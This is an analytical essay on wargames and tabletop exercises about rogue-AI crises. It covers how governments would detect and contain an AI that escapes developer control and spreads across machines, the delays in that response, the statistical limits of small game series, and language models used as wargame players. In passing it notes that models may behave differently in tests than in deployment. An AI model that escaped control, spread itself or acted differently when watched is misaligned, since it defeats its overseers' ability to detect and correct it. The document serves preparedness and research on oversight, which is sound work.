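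The test cases also show how much a threshold leaves out. In one, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its internal systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this case because the AI was a possible means of detecting the danger and did not cause it. That boundary is reasonable for a system about AI incidents, but it leaves out a company's failure to pass on a warning, which is the kind of delay that worried the European officials.

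China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the Chinese standards committee TC260 has adopted a framework of this kind for AI. The paper proposes using tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds and pre-planned safety measures in the first two phases. A government with such a system knows which procedure to start, but someone still has to decide when to move from monitoring to response.

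### Judging a model without its developer

The European officials had no reliable way to evaluate FlowGPT, so they had to rely on risk assessments that its developer provided voluntarily and that might be biased. A government may lack people who can test a model, and it may also not hear about an incident. Hiring testers helps with the first problem but not the second. If an agent misbehaved inside a company's data centre, even a government with an excellent laboratory would not know until the company reported it, and would then need the company's logs to reconstruct what had happened.

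Somani and colleagues describe the same dependence outside the games. Detecting a loss of control relies on pre-release tests and monitoring by the developers, with limited checking by independent evaluators. They add that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Independent testing would therefore remove one source of bias, the developer's interest in a reassuring result, but the result could still be wrong.

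Players in RAND's economic games, who faced mass unemployment rather than a cyberattack, had related worries. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends that governments learn to evaluate the most advanced systems independently instead of relying on what AI companies report about themselves. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also calls for more AI expertise in government and more wargames. The recommendation recurs across very different problems, which is moderately good evidence for it, although all these reports come from RAND.

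In a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, the crisis centred on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. IST held the simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Some participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign powers, including China. They received the intelligence after hearing about IST's research on AI risks, and later learned of signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and of a possible discovery of AGI by China.

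These additions make it harder to know whom to ask. The laboratory's engineers are the best source of information if it has lost control of its own model, but their computers and messages may be compromised if a foreign intelligence service has got inside the laboratory. Participants had to verify what they were hearing while they argued about containment and the legal limits on government action. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all.

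The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) concludes that existing crisis-response models may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. The published account leaves out how many people took part, what they decided and how the scenario ended, so readers can't check the conclusion against the players' decisions. The institute later published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which applies an intelligence method called indications and warning. Analysts using this method decide in advance which signs would point to a danger, then watch for them. The institute planned to keep monitoring the risk this way. A list of warning signs could shorten the argument over what an ambiguous report means, if someone outside the laboratory can see the signs.

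Some signs do appear outside the developer's systems. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* includes a group of test incidents linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors identified these incidents without data from the AI systems. A government could similarly notice a rogue AI through unusual payments or purchases of computing power, but perhaps only after the AI had begun to spread.

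### Acting against a company the government has backed

For the European players, acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that their own government had made a mistake, acting against a strategic asset, and accepting the political and economic damage. Ministers in the exercise therefore had a reason to wait that better technical evidence would not remove. A minister who is convinced that the model is dangerous may still hope the developer fixes it before anyone has to announce a failure.

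The organisers wrote this conflict into the scenario, so the exercise doesn't show how often it would arise. But real governments have similar interests at stake. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, points out that building AI infrastructure now supports much of the economy, so slowing it could do considerable damage. Players in RAND's economic games also feared that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight.

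This cause of delay is probably stronger in a real crisis than in a game. The officials in the exercise did not have to face voters or explain to a finance minister why a subsidised company was about to collapse, yet the issue still dominated part of their discussion.

Public money can also help a government act sooner. Shamir and colleagues suggest using funding and procurement to get more information from developers. A state could, for example, make a grant conditional on the company reporting serious incidents within a day and giving government testers access. It would have to negotiate these terms before paying, while the company still wanted the money. The funding relationship makes ministers reluctant to shut a model down, but with these terms it could also give them earlier warning that the model had become dangerous.

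### Slow attribution and unclear responsibility at home

A government can also lose time because nobody knows who is in charge. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* draws on seven two-hour games about a Chinese influence campaign, none of which involved a rogue AI.

In these games, the mixture of protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage slowed efforts to work out who was behind events. It could also make it unclear who should respond, because each activity could fall to a different agency. If someone set fire to a data centre, the local police would investigate arson, while the federal government might investigate an act by a foreign state. The two might not realise for days that they were investigating the same campaign.

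RAND found that state and local officials may have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. A rogue AI could cause the same difficulty. If agents interfered with the water supply in three states, each state's engineers might treat the problem as a local fault, and only someone comparing all three would see a pattern. RAND recommends naming a clear lead for campaigns that cross jurisdictions.

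The evidence for the gap between federal and state officials is weaker than the evidence on attribution. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. All of them played members of the Principals Committee, a federal body, and none played a governor or a city's emergency manager. The players could see that they had no good way to reach the states, but the games could not show what state officials would have done while they waited, or whether those officials would have managed well enough without federal help.

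### Talks that take longer than the crisis

The European officials agreed that they needed international cooperation, since the model and the attacks crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow. They also disagreed about whom to include. Some information could have gone only to a few trusted allies, or to a much wider group that included potential adversaries. A small group can agree quickly, but it would leave out China, which might be running the same open-weight model on thousands of machines.

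The players in each session formed a single Cabinet, so this cause of delay is partly their own expectation. Experienced officials may be good judges of how slowly such talks go, and the Societal Warfare players made a similar judgement. They wanted joint attribution with allies but found the mechanisms for it lacking.

The officials proposed a multilateral framework that governments could activate quickly. It would need a common threshold for declaring an emergency. If one government declares an emergency when an AI has spread to three countries, and another waits until someone has died, the first will spend the opening days of the crisis trying to persuade the second to act. Discussion of a common threshold could start from TC260's 2025 safety framework, an official Chinese text that calls for greater consensus on tackling loss-of-control risks together.

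### How the delays add up

Some of these delays follow one another and some can overlap, which affects how much time each remedy would save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer takes three days to disclose an incident. The government then needs five days to assess the model, two to agree that this is an emergency and two to decide to act against the developer. It opens talks with other governments only after that, and the talks take twelve days. If the number of machines running the AI doubles every three days, it will grow 256-fold over the 24 days this process takes.

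| What the government changes | Total delay | Growth in machines running the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 days | 256 times |
| It opens talks as soon as the developer discloses | 15 days | 32 times |
| It also agrees on a threshold beforehand | 15 days | 32 times |
| It opens talks early under a ready framework that cuts them to four days, but has no threshold | 12 days | 16 times |
| It has early talks, the framework and the threshold | 10 days | About 10 times |

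In the third row, the threshold saves no time because it removes two days of debate at home while the government is still waiting for the talks to finish. Once a framework has shortened the talks, the same threshold saves two days. A country that fixed only the cause of delay its officials complained about most might therefore still act just as late.

Earlier disclosure shortens the delay in every row, because the other steps can't begin until the developer reports. If the developer reported on the first day instead of the third, the delay would fall by two days whatever else the government did. Reporting duties are therefore a good place to start, even though they get less attention in these exercises than emergency powers.

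Opening talks early would also mean telling foreign governments about a danger that ministers had not yet assessed and that a domestic company might have caused. Some ministers would want to wait until they were sure.

### What governments and laboratories have rehearsed

In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA led what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes a four-hour session at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, where more than 50 AI experts from government and industry practised sharing information during a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. An executive from Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, described the incident as the compromise of a critical AI system, so the AI was the target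 of an attack and had not escaped human control.

CISA used the exercise to develop a playbook for cooperation between AI companies, security firms, infrastructure operators and government. This helps directly with disclosure, because people who have practised together know whom to call. It does less for the other causes of delay. A company whose own model has escaped has much more to hide than one that has been hacked and wants the government's help.

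Less is public about other government exercises. In his account of the Biden administration's planning for AGI, Jake Sullivan confirms that officials played the American and Chinese sides but does not describe what happened. The European exercises are partly governmental, since the UK AI Security Institute helped develop them and serving officials played. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that members and staff of two House committees played a CSIS game in July 2026 about Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis. That game also did not include a rogue AI.

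AI companies use private exercises to prepare executives for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan reprinted in October 2026. Much of the effort goes into educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians propose afterwards. Anthropic declined to comment.

The report does not mention a joint exercise between laboratories or with a government, so it is unclear whether the companies have practised telling officials that something has gone wrong. The rest of the response depends on that step, and a company that has rehearsed its testimony to Congress thoroughly could still be slow to take it.

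### When acting fast would be a mistake

Exercises may also make speed look better than it is. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that games give players a strong bias towards action that doesn't match reality. Players who have set aside an afternoon for a crisis want to act, and they can order a power grid disconnected without cutting power to a real hospital. RAND's standard format also has no foreign players who could misread a hasty move.

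Players noticed some of the dangers. The Robot Insurgency groups feared that their own shutdowns might cause harm, and some worried about vigilantes. In the European sessions, officials found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings. Players in the economic games worried that rushing to adopt AI to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but they also feared losing ground if they slowed down.

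But not all players feared acting too quickly. Some of the Two Moonshots players that Predd and colleagues studied would have bypassed normal procedures to win the race to AGI. People who believe they are in such a race, perhaps wrongly, can evidently set aside a good deal of caution.

According to the Axios report, the laboratories' planners assume that after a real disaster, Democrats will move fast to shut down AI if they control Congress, and will run into difficulties. Experts question whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, because many open-weight models are already on private computers. Most security professionals also think that defenders will need AI to fight a rogue AI. The companies have an interest in this argument because a shutdown would ruin them, but the Robot Insurgency players, who had no such interest, had similar doubts about shutdowns.

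Real governments may also act faster than the players expect. A Democratic aide pointed out to Axios that the parties had cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic. Those examples concern legislation and spending, so they give less reason to expect quick action in the first days of an emergency, when officials don't yet know what has happened.

A threshold can reduce delay without encouraging haste if it starts with steps that are easy to reverse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government receives 1,000 warnings about AI systems, of which 20 concern real emergencies. It could set its threshold low or high:

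| Threshold | Real emergencies caught | Real emergencies missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| High | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |

If the government shut down data centres at the low threshold, it would order 98 unnecessary shutdowns, but if it waited for the high threshold, it would miss eight real emergencies. It can avoid both by using the low threshold only to call in technical experts, tell the developer to preserve its logs and alert allied governments. It can then keep the high threshold for measures that do serious damage if the alarm is false.

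Several preparations that officials asked for would save time in the same way. If a government has already reviewed how exposed each power company and hospital is to AI-enabled attacks, it can decide in hours which to protect first. Testers who already have access to a model don't have to negotiate for it during the crisis. Somani and colleagues also recommend protected channels for a developer's employees to report dangers, and regular exercises of each company's escalation procedures. Like the other preparations, these don't oblige a minister to shut anything down.

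Containment measures commit a government further. Gruetzemacher (2026), who also helped design Intelligence Rising, argues that very little work addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. He proposes a framework that combines containing and neutralising the AI with making infrastructure and institutions more resilient. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Developers therefore have to build and test ways to cut off their models before an emergency, but the decision to use them can be left to people who have seen the evidence.

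## How much can be concluded from a few games?

A single run can show that a problem exists. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a homeland-security game in which a state emergency agency discovered that it had to request federal help formally rather than wait for it to arrive. The agency could confirm this by looking up the rule, without repeating the game. But a single run can't show how often something would happen. Lawfare, a national-security publication, points out that a game played once represents "a" potential future, which may not be the most likely one.

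Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". A game can indicate what might happen and what might cause it. Someone then has to judge whether the same causes operate outside the game.

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines but had no list of them. Anyone can check whether such a list exists by asking the government. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that at least one party usually cheats on an AI treaty. Because this is a claim about frequency, checking it would take many more games or, better, evidence from real treaties.

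### Talking about a decision and making one

Some of what happens in a game is real. In a naval game that tests how commanders communicate, the battle is imaginary, but the players really do pass orders and lose messages, so Rubel thinks researchers can treat the record of those messages as experimental data. The argument in Robot Insurgency about who attacked Los Angeles was real in the same sense. A researcher could time it and note which evidence changed the players' minds, but that would not show whether their policy would have worked.

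Rubel is stricter about sessions that produce only talk. He does not count them as wargames and would give their results less weight. Practitioners call such a session a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) make a similar distinction in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*. Their definition, which Tecott (2022) quotes in *Article Review 157*, requires human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. RAND's standard sessions lack such outcomes, because the second turn comes regardless of what the group decided in the first.

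By both standards, Robot Insurgency is a structured discussion and Intelligence Rising is a game. A discussion can still support RAND's main finding that players' advice depended on whom they suspected, because that finding is about how people reason.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend wargames for studying rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe. They argue that games have more "ecological validity" than surveys, meaning that people behave more as they would in real life, because players are more immersed, may have held the jobs in question, interact with each other and face the results of their choices. Tecott, who taught at the Naval War College, accepts that this may make a game better than a survey, but doubts that it makes a game realistic enough to show how leaders would act with millions of lives at risk.

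### Four kinds of policy game

Ellie Bartels's 2020 dissertation, as summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, divides games that inform policy into four types. The AI exercises in the last column are the closest matches, though their organisers may not have designed them with this scheme in mind.

| Type | What the organisers want to learn | Nearest match among AI exercises |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | How experts think a problem works and may develop | Tsunami, on relations between states after AGI |
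| Alternative conditions | How decisions change when circumstances do | The two AI Futures games, one with a worried Washington and one with a worried Beijing |
| Innovation | Which new options people can find | The search for no-regret responses in Robot Insurgency |
| Evaluation | How well players' actions meet a set standard | A drill of an AI company's escalation procedure |

Showing that a circumstance affects what players decide requires comparing games in which that circumstance differs. The two AI Futures games took this approach, but each was run only once, which is too few to show an effect.

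Gruetzemacher and colleagues place Intelligence Rising closer to teaching games than to any of Bartels's types, all of which involve collecting data. A teacher can run a good session without recording how often treaties fail, but researchers who later want that number have to reconstruct it from memory, as the three facilitators did.

### Do role-players predict real decisions?

Some research suggests that role-play can help with forecasting as well. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Forecasting Principles*, report comparisons of ways to forecast what the parties to a conflict will decide. According to Avin and colleagues, both experts and novices did terribly when researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When participants took the parties' roles and interacted with each other, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. Avin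 and colleagues think this is because nobody, however expert, can work through several characters' competing aims and reactions alone.

This evidence favours games with a team playing China over RAND's usual format. An American player guessing what China would do is in the same position as the unaided expert, even with eleven colleagues in the room. The guess might improve if someone played China and negotiated on its behalf.

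Roles also affect how people read evidence. In a 1961 study by Cyert, March and Starbuck, people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. Babcock and colleagues found in 1995 that role-players interpreted the same briefing in ways that suited their side. Real negotiators do this too, which may be part of why role-play resembles real disputes. This bias is also a reason to distrust any one player's opinion of how the crisis would end.

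The comparison has limits as a guide to rogue AI. Researchers can score a forecast only if they know how the conflict ended. Whoever writes the role sheets can know this too, and may include the facts that turned out to matter while leaving out dozens that seemed important at the time. Someone writing a rogue-AI scenario doesn't know which facts will matter. Beating unaided judgement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a method can be much better than a very poor one and still often be wrong.

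A rogue AI would also be unprecedented. Role-players in an ordinary dispute can draw on their experience of how people bargain and lose their tempers. That experience may still help with the human side of an AI crisis, such as judging how a president would react to a refusal from Beijing. But it does not help anyone estimate how fast the AI agents would spread or what goals they would have, and the humans' decisions depend on both.

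John Hanley, whose work Rubel uses, ranks problems by how little people know about them. In some, people know the odds, as when they search for a submarine whose likely positions they can calculate. In others, the situation is clear but the result depends on what opponents choose. Hanley uses the term structural indeterminacy for the far end of the ranking, where people understand too little of the problem to reduce it to odds or choices. Role-players can make an opponent's choices, but they can't supply missing facts about a machine that nobody has built.

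Armstrong's condition about large changes suggests that role-play may still be the best method available for an unprecedented crisis. But it may be less accurate in such a crisis than in the disputes where researchers have tested it.

Repeating the game does not remove this doubt. If each group has a 60 per cent chance of choosing whichever of two policies real leaders would choose, the majority of five groups will be right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of 43 groups 91 per cent. But if a shared misunderstanding lowers each group's chance to 40 per cent, the majority of five will be right only 32 per cent of the time and the majority of 43 only 9 per cent, so more games would make people more confident in the wrong answer.

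### When the scenario supplies the answer

In June 2001, former governors, health officials and security experts played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, criticise its assumption that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each patient infects three people. The designers' assumption produced an epidemic that the players could do little to stop.

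Nunn later told Congress that the game had convinced him public health was a national-security issue that the country was unprepared for. He may have been right, but the players' desperation was poor evidence for it. Perla and McGrady, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, add that later exercises applied some of the same assumptions to other diseases.

Robot Insurgency made a comparable choice by letting the agents spread worldwide within a week. If they had reached only a few hundred servers, the report might have been about the importance of acting quickly.

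Designers can also distort a game by leaving something out. Perla and McGrady use the term "sanitary fantasy" for a game in which nothing goes wrong that would embarrass its designers. Their example is a game about the Iraq war with nothing like the prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib. The agents in Robot Insurgency have no known owner, so no player has to tell the president that an American company released them. The European exercises on FlowGPT did include such an embarrassment, the government's support for the developer.

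### Umpires and dice

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their early games depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about AI and politics (the facilitator's "world model"). They tried to compensate by keeping up with research.

Rubel distinguishes games where fixed rules settle each move from games where umpires do. Umpires sometimes decide what situation the next round requires, then work out what must have happened to produce it. Such a game can expose a flaw in a plan, but Rubel thinks it can't show "who would win". Tecott similarly criticizes adjudicators who hurry, explain little and push the story where they want it to go. Intelligence Rising relies on umpires' rulings for most policies, so its evidence about who would win an AI race is weak.

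Lucky dice rolls can also decide a game. Rubel recalls a student whose large fleet lost to a small one after the enemy rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000. The student protested, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" The hopeful ending at The Curve depended on a roll that gave the AIs good values. Repeating a game many times would show how much its outcome depended on luck, but most groups play only once.

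### Who plays, and what they risk

In at least ten of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, most players were professionals in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work. So in a majority of the games, most players had chosen a career that gave them strong views on the subject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this makes the players' actions more realistic. It probably does when someone plays the head of an AI laboratory, but a real finance minister or general may never have thought about misalignment.

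Players' backgrounds also affected what they did. Those with technical training focused on capabilities and research, while those from policy or business focused on institutions and markets. Players often resisted the idea that one company could grow rich enough to dominate the future. The facilitators suspect this resistance reflects a failure of imagination, and mention the East India Company as a precedent. If most players dismiss a possibility, even 43 games may provide little evidence about it.

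Inviting the same people repeatedly can make a finding look more solid than it is. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a result the more often it appeared across games. The same senior experts tended to attend game after game and make the same comments, so the organisation was mostly counting their opinions. RAND's analysts played in several of its AI scenarios. If an analyst who favours a back channel to Beijing plays in five of them, that recommendation may appear in five sets of notes.

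The stakes in these games are imaginary, and Rubel thinks this makes players too aggressive. Nobody dies, no subordinate protests at a reckless order, and players don't have to plan for what happens after the last move. In games during the Cold War, players of American naval forces commonly lost groups of amphibious ships by leaving them exposed. The first strikes in Intelligence Rising fit this pattern, as does the fact that no team delayed deployment in the final round, so real leaders would probably do these things less often.

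The same bias makes some other results more believable. Officials in the European exercises hesitated even though the setting encouraged them to act and a wrong decision would have hurt nobody. Real ministers would have more reason to hesitate. Robot Insurgency players' doubts about mass shutdowns deserve extra weight for the same reason.

### Notes, sponsors and funders

RAND's notetakers and analysts have to interpret what players meant. A player who says "We need Beijing on the phone" may want to ask for help or deliver a threat. An analyst looking for cooperation could count either as support for cooperation. RAND could reduce this risk by having two people independently classify each group's recommendation and publishing how often they agreed.

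Organisers' aims may also affect the results. Intelligence Rising is meant partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and since 2024 it has belonged to a charity with that purpose. The Long Term Future Fund, then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid for the early work. The fund also supported the study of the 43 games, as did a private donor, Ramana Kumar. About half of those games earned the facilitators nothing, so money from clients is unlikely to explain the results, but the wish to warn people might. Tecott notes that a designer who wants players to leave worried about escalation may build a very different game from one who wants to measure how often escalation happens.

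Rubel doubts that sponsors are ever objective about their own games, and thinks contractors who hope for more work have a reason to reassure sponsors. When Japanese naval staff played through their plan before the Battle of Midway in 1942, someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones during the raid. The planners seem to have ignored the question, because their plan relied on surprise and they had no time to write another. A private exercise at an AI company could raise an equally unwelcome question, such as whether the company's delay in reporting an AI's escape had made the AI unstoppable. Outsiders would not know whether anyone had asked it.

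Publishing exercise records would help with several of these problems. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, reports that Hoover wants to create an open archive of wargames. If the archive included AI exercises with their scripts, rulings and notes, other researchers could check whether a finding came from the players.

### The case for exploratory games

Most organisers do not present their games as experiments, and some of these objections matter less when a game is used for teaching. Perla and McGrady argue that a good game gives people "synthetic experience". Players make decisions, defend them to colleagues and deal with the results, so they remember the lesson better than they would a lecture. A minister who has had to decide in a game whether to disconnect a power grid may ask better questions in a real emergency, even a quite different one. The US Navy's games of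 the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who later won the Pacific war. Such preparation does not always work. A game that the federal emergency agency FEMA held in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina.

Avin and colleagues also value games for the unlikely events they produce. One run in which a company's employees leak its model is enough to make people ask how they would respond. They can write a basic plan without knowing whether the chance of a leak is 2 per cent or 20.

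Critics often object to how quickly AI develops in these games. Avin and colleagues chose a fast pace partly because nobody can play the politics of 2100 realistically, and partly because decision-makers would need to be ready if the changes did come within decades. The pace was faster than their median estimates, and they hoped it would persuade players that progress might surprise them. They mentioned the assumption in every debrief. Four years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the fast pace had been more accurate than they had expected. This supports the designers' judgement about technology but does not test their assumptions about how governments behave.

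The defence applies to claims such as "this could happen" and "officials have no plan for it", but not to claims about what usually happens, which reports on exploratory games often include. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for example, write that good outcomes "almost always" require coordination. This is advice they give after watching many games, not a measured rate.

Teaching games also need accurate facts, perhaps more than research games do. Perla and McGrady warn that a vivid story can persuade players of something false. President Clinton became alarmed about biological terrorism in 1998 after reading the novel *The Cobra Event*. The White House ran a wargame on the subject around the same time, and he later asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The money may have been well spent, but an inaccurate novel could have alarmed him just as much.

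### What four runs can prove

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China once they knew an AI was responsible. If only 40 per cent of such groups would want this, four out of four would still want it about 2.6 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A standard 95 per cent confidence interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so its lower limit is about 40 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with fewer than half of all such groups wanting to cooperate.

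The general formula for the lower limit is 0.025^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs that all gave the same result.

| Unanimous runs | Lower limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 6 | 54% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 26 | 87% |
| 43 | 92% |

These limits assume that the runs are independent, and the 43 games of Intelligence Rising were not. Three people facilitated them and regularly exchanged lessons. If each led about 14 games, and results under the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.2 (a figure invented for illustration), the 43 games would carry as much information as about 12 independent ones. The lower limit would fall from 92 to 73 per cent. If the facilitator's beliefs completely determined the result, the games would count as only three observations, and the lower limit would be 29 per cent.

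No team delayed its final deployment for safety reasons in any of the 43 games. If the games were independent, the same calculation would put the true rate below about 8 per cent, but with three effective observations it could be as high as 71 per cent. Rare events are also easy to miss in a small series, since an event with a one-in-ten chance per run has a 66 per cent chance of not occurring in four runs.

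Comparing two versions of a game takes many more runs. Say that 50 per cent of groups cooperate in one version and 80 per cent in the other, and that researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of runs they need for each version is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

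Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average, 0.65. The top of the fraction is about 3.46 and the bottom is 0.09, which gives 38.5. They therefore need 39 runs of each version, and would need far more to detect a smaller difference.

| Cooperation rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

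With four runs of each version, the difference would be statistically significant on a standard exact test only if all four groups cooperated in one version and none did in the other. If the true cooperation rates were 50 and 80 per cent, that would happen less than 3 per cent of the time.

Mistakes in the notes further increase the number of runs needed. If analysts misread the recommendation in 15 per cent of sessions, true rates of 50 and 80 per cent would look like 50 and 71 per cent. The researchers would then need 84 runs of each version instead of 39.

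Human players are expensive, and War on the Rocks reports that small series of games with many uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming. Some designers of experimental games have moved them online for this reason, and others use language models as players.

### An experiment on attribution and China

Researchers could test RAND's finding about attribution with a modified Robot Insurgency. They would vary whether players know from the start that a rogue AI is responsible, and whether a second team plays China.

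| | No Chinese team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| **Culprit uncertain** | Americans weigh China against a rogue AI and choose a policy | Both teams doubt each other while they negotiate |
| **Rogue AI confirmed** | Americans know the culprit and choose a policy | Both teams know the culprit and negotiate |

The main outcome must be possible in all four versions, such as whether the American team offers, within the first hour, to tell China which networks the agents have entered. The researchers would write down the definition before the first run, and two people who don't know which version they are reading would classify the transcripts. In the versions with a Chinese team, the researchers could also record whether that team accepts the offer, how long the bargaining takes and whether either side secretly breaks the deal. They would need to give both teams the same confirmation from a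 source both trust. Otherwise, they would be testing whether China believes American intelligence.

About 20 runs of each version, or 80 in all, would be enough to measure the effect of each change separately. Each comparison uses every run, so 40 groups with a confirmed culprit are compared with 40 without one. Learning whether one change alters the effect of the other by a similar amount, for example whether a Chinese team matters more when the culprit is uncertain, would take roughly four times as many runs. With six people on each team, the 80 runs would require 720 players.

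That is a lot of people, but RAND says it has run hundreds of AI simulations. It has spread them over many scenarios, which suits a search for unexpected problems. RAND would learn much more about this scenario by running it eighty times, but less about the range of possible crises.

Researchers should assign groups to the four versions at random, with officials and analysts divided evenly among them. Each facilitator should lead all four versions equally often, so that one facilitator's beliefs don't affect only one version. Before any discussion, players could also privately write down how likely they are to recommend cooperation. Four groups of 12 would then provide 48 separate answers about individual judgement, but only four group decisions.

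A pilot could start with the two versions that include a Chinese team, since RAND has the least experience with them. Finding people to play China would be the hardest part. Tecott lists representing an adversary's thinking among the main obstacles to learning from wargames, and 40 teams of Americans could all make the same mistake about Beijing. Researchers could recruit some teams of former diplomats who have negotiated with China and others of Chinese scholars, and see whether the two groups bargain differently.

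## Can language models stand in for human players?

Finding 720 people for one experiment would be hard. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play the same 80 games in a few hours. The organisers could then change one fact in the briefing and run all 80 again. According to War on the Rocks, language models can play hundreds of games in hours, while human players take months to play dozens. The computer also records everything each player writes, so nobody has to reconstruct the games from memory.

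Attempts to replace human players with computer models began before language models existed. In the 1980s, RAND had a system in which either people or programs could play. Other early attempts produced more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons. The question now is whether language models play more like people than those programs did.

### How a game without people works

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Snow Globe, a system that Hogan and Brennen built at IQT Labs. The lab is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. One language model moderates the game and others play it. Each player receives a record of the game so far, a description of its character and the question of what it does next, and can answer with any action. If several players form a team, a designated leader combines their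 answers into one.

The moderator then adjudicates. Its instructions are to combine the players' plans into a story of what happens over a period such as the next month, and to "include unexpected consequences". Without the second instruction, the story would tend to include only what the players had planned. The moderator sometimes invents plans that no player made, which would be a serious fault in a game about treaties. If it wrote that Beijing had secretly restarted an AI project, the record would show a defection that the Chinese player never chose.

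Other designs give players a fixed menu of actions, which makes the results much easier to count but prevents players from proposing anything the designers left out.

### Escalation in the first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put copies of a single model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

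All the models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without any attack, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. They also tended to build up their armed forces. Nuclear strikes were rare, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered one. In the scenario without an initial attack, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, compared with 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

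The escalation score weights extreme actions heavily. A nuclear strike adds 60 points and a de-escalatory action subtracts two, so it takes 30 de-escalatory actions to offset one strike. The peaceful scenario was also less neutral than it sounds, because some countries were described as wanting to change the world order. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did too little testing of countries without conflicting goals.

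Later work has not isolated the effect of those goals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on the same design but changes the countries, scenarios, menu and models all at once, so it would be hard to trace any difference in the models' behavior to one change.

### The same crisis played by experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had people and language models play the same wargame. The human players were 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The teams first recommend rules for using force, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they plan a response after the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

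In the simulated games, a single model wrote the discussion of a six-person team and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. By this measure, the more capable models resembled the experts less.

Even these matches are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because they mean only that the researchers found no significant difference. If half the human teams chose an action, a standard test with this many games would miss a true difference of 15 percentage points more than half the time.

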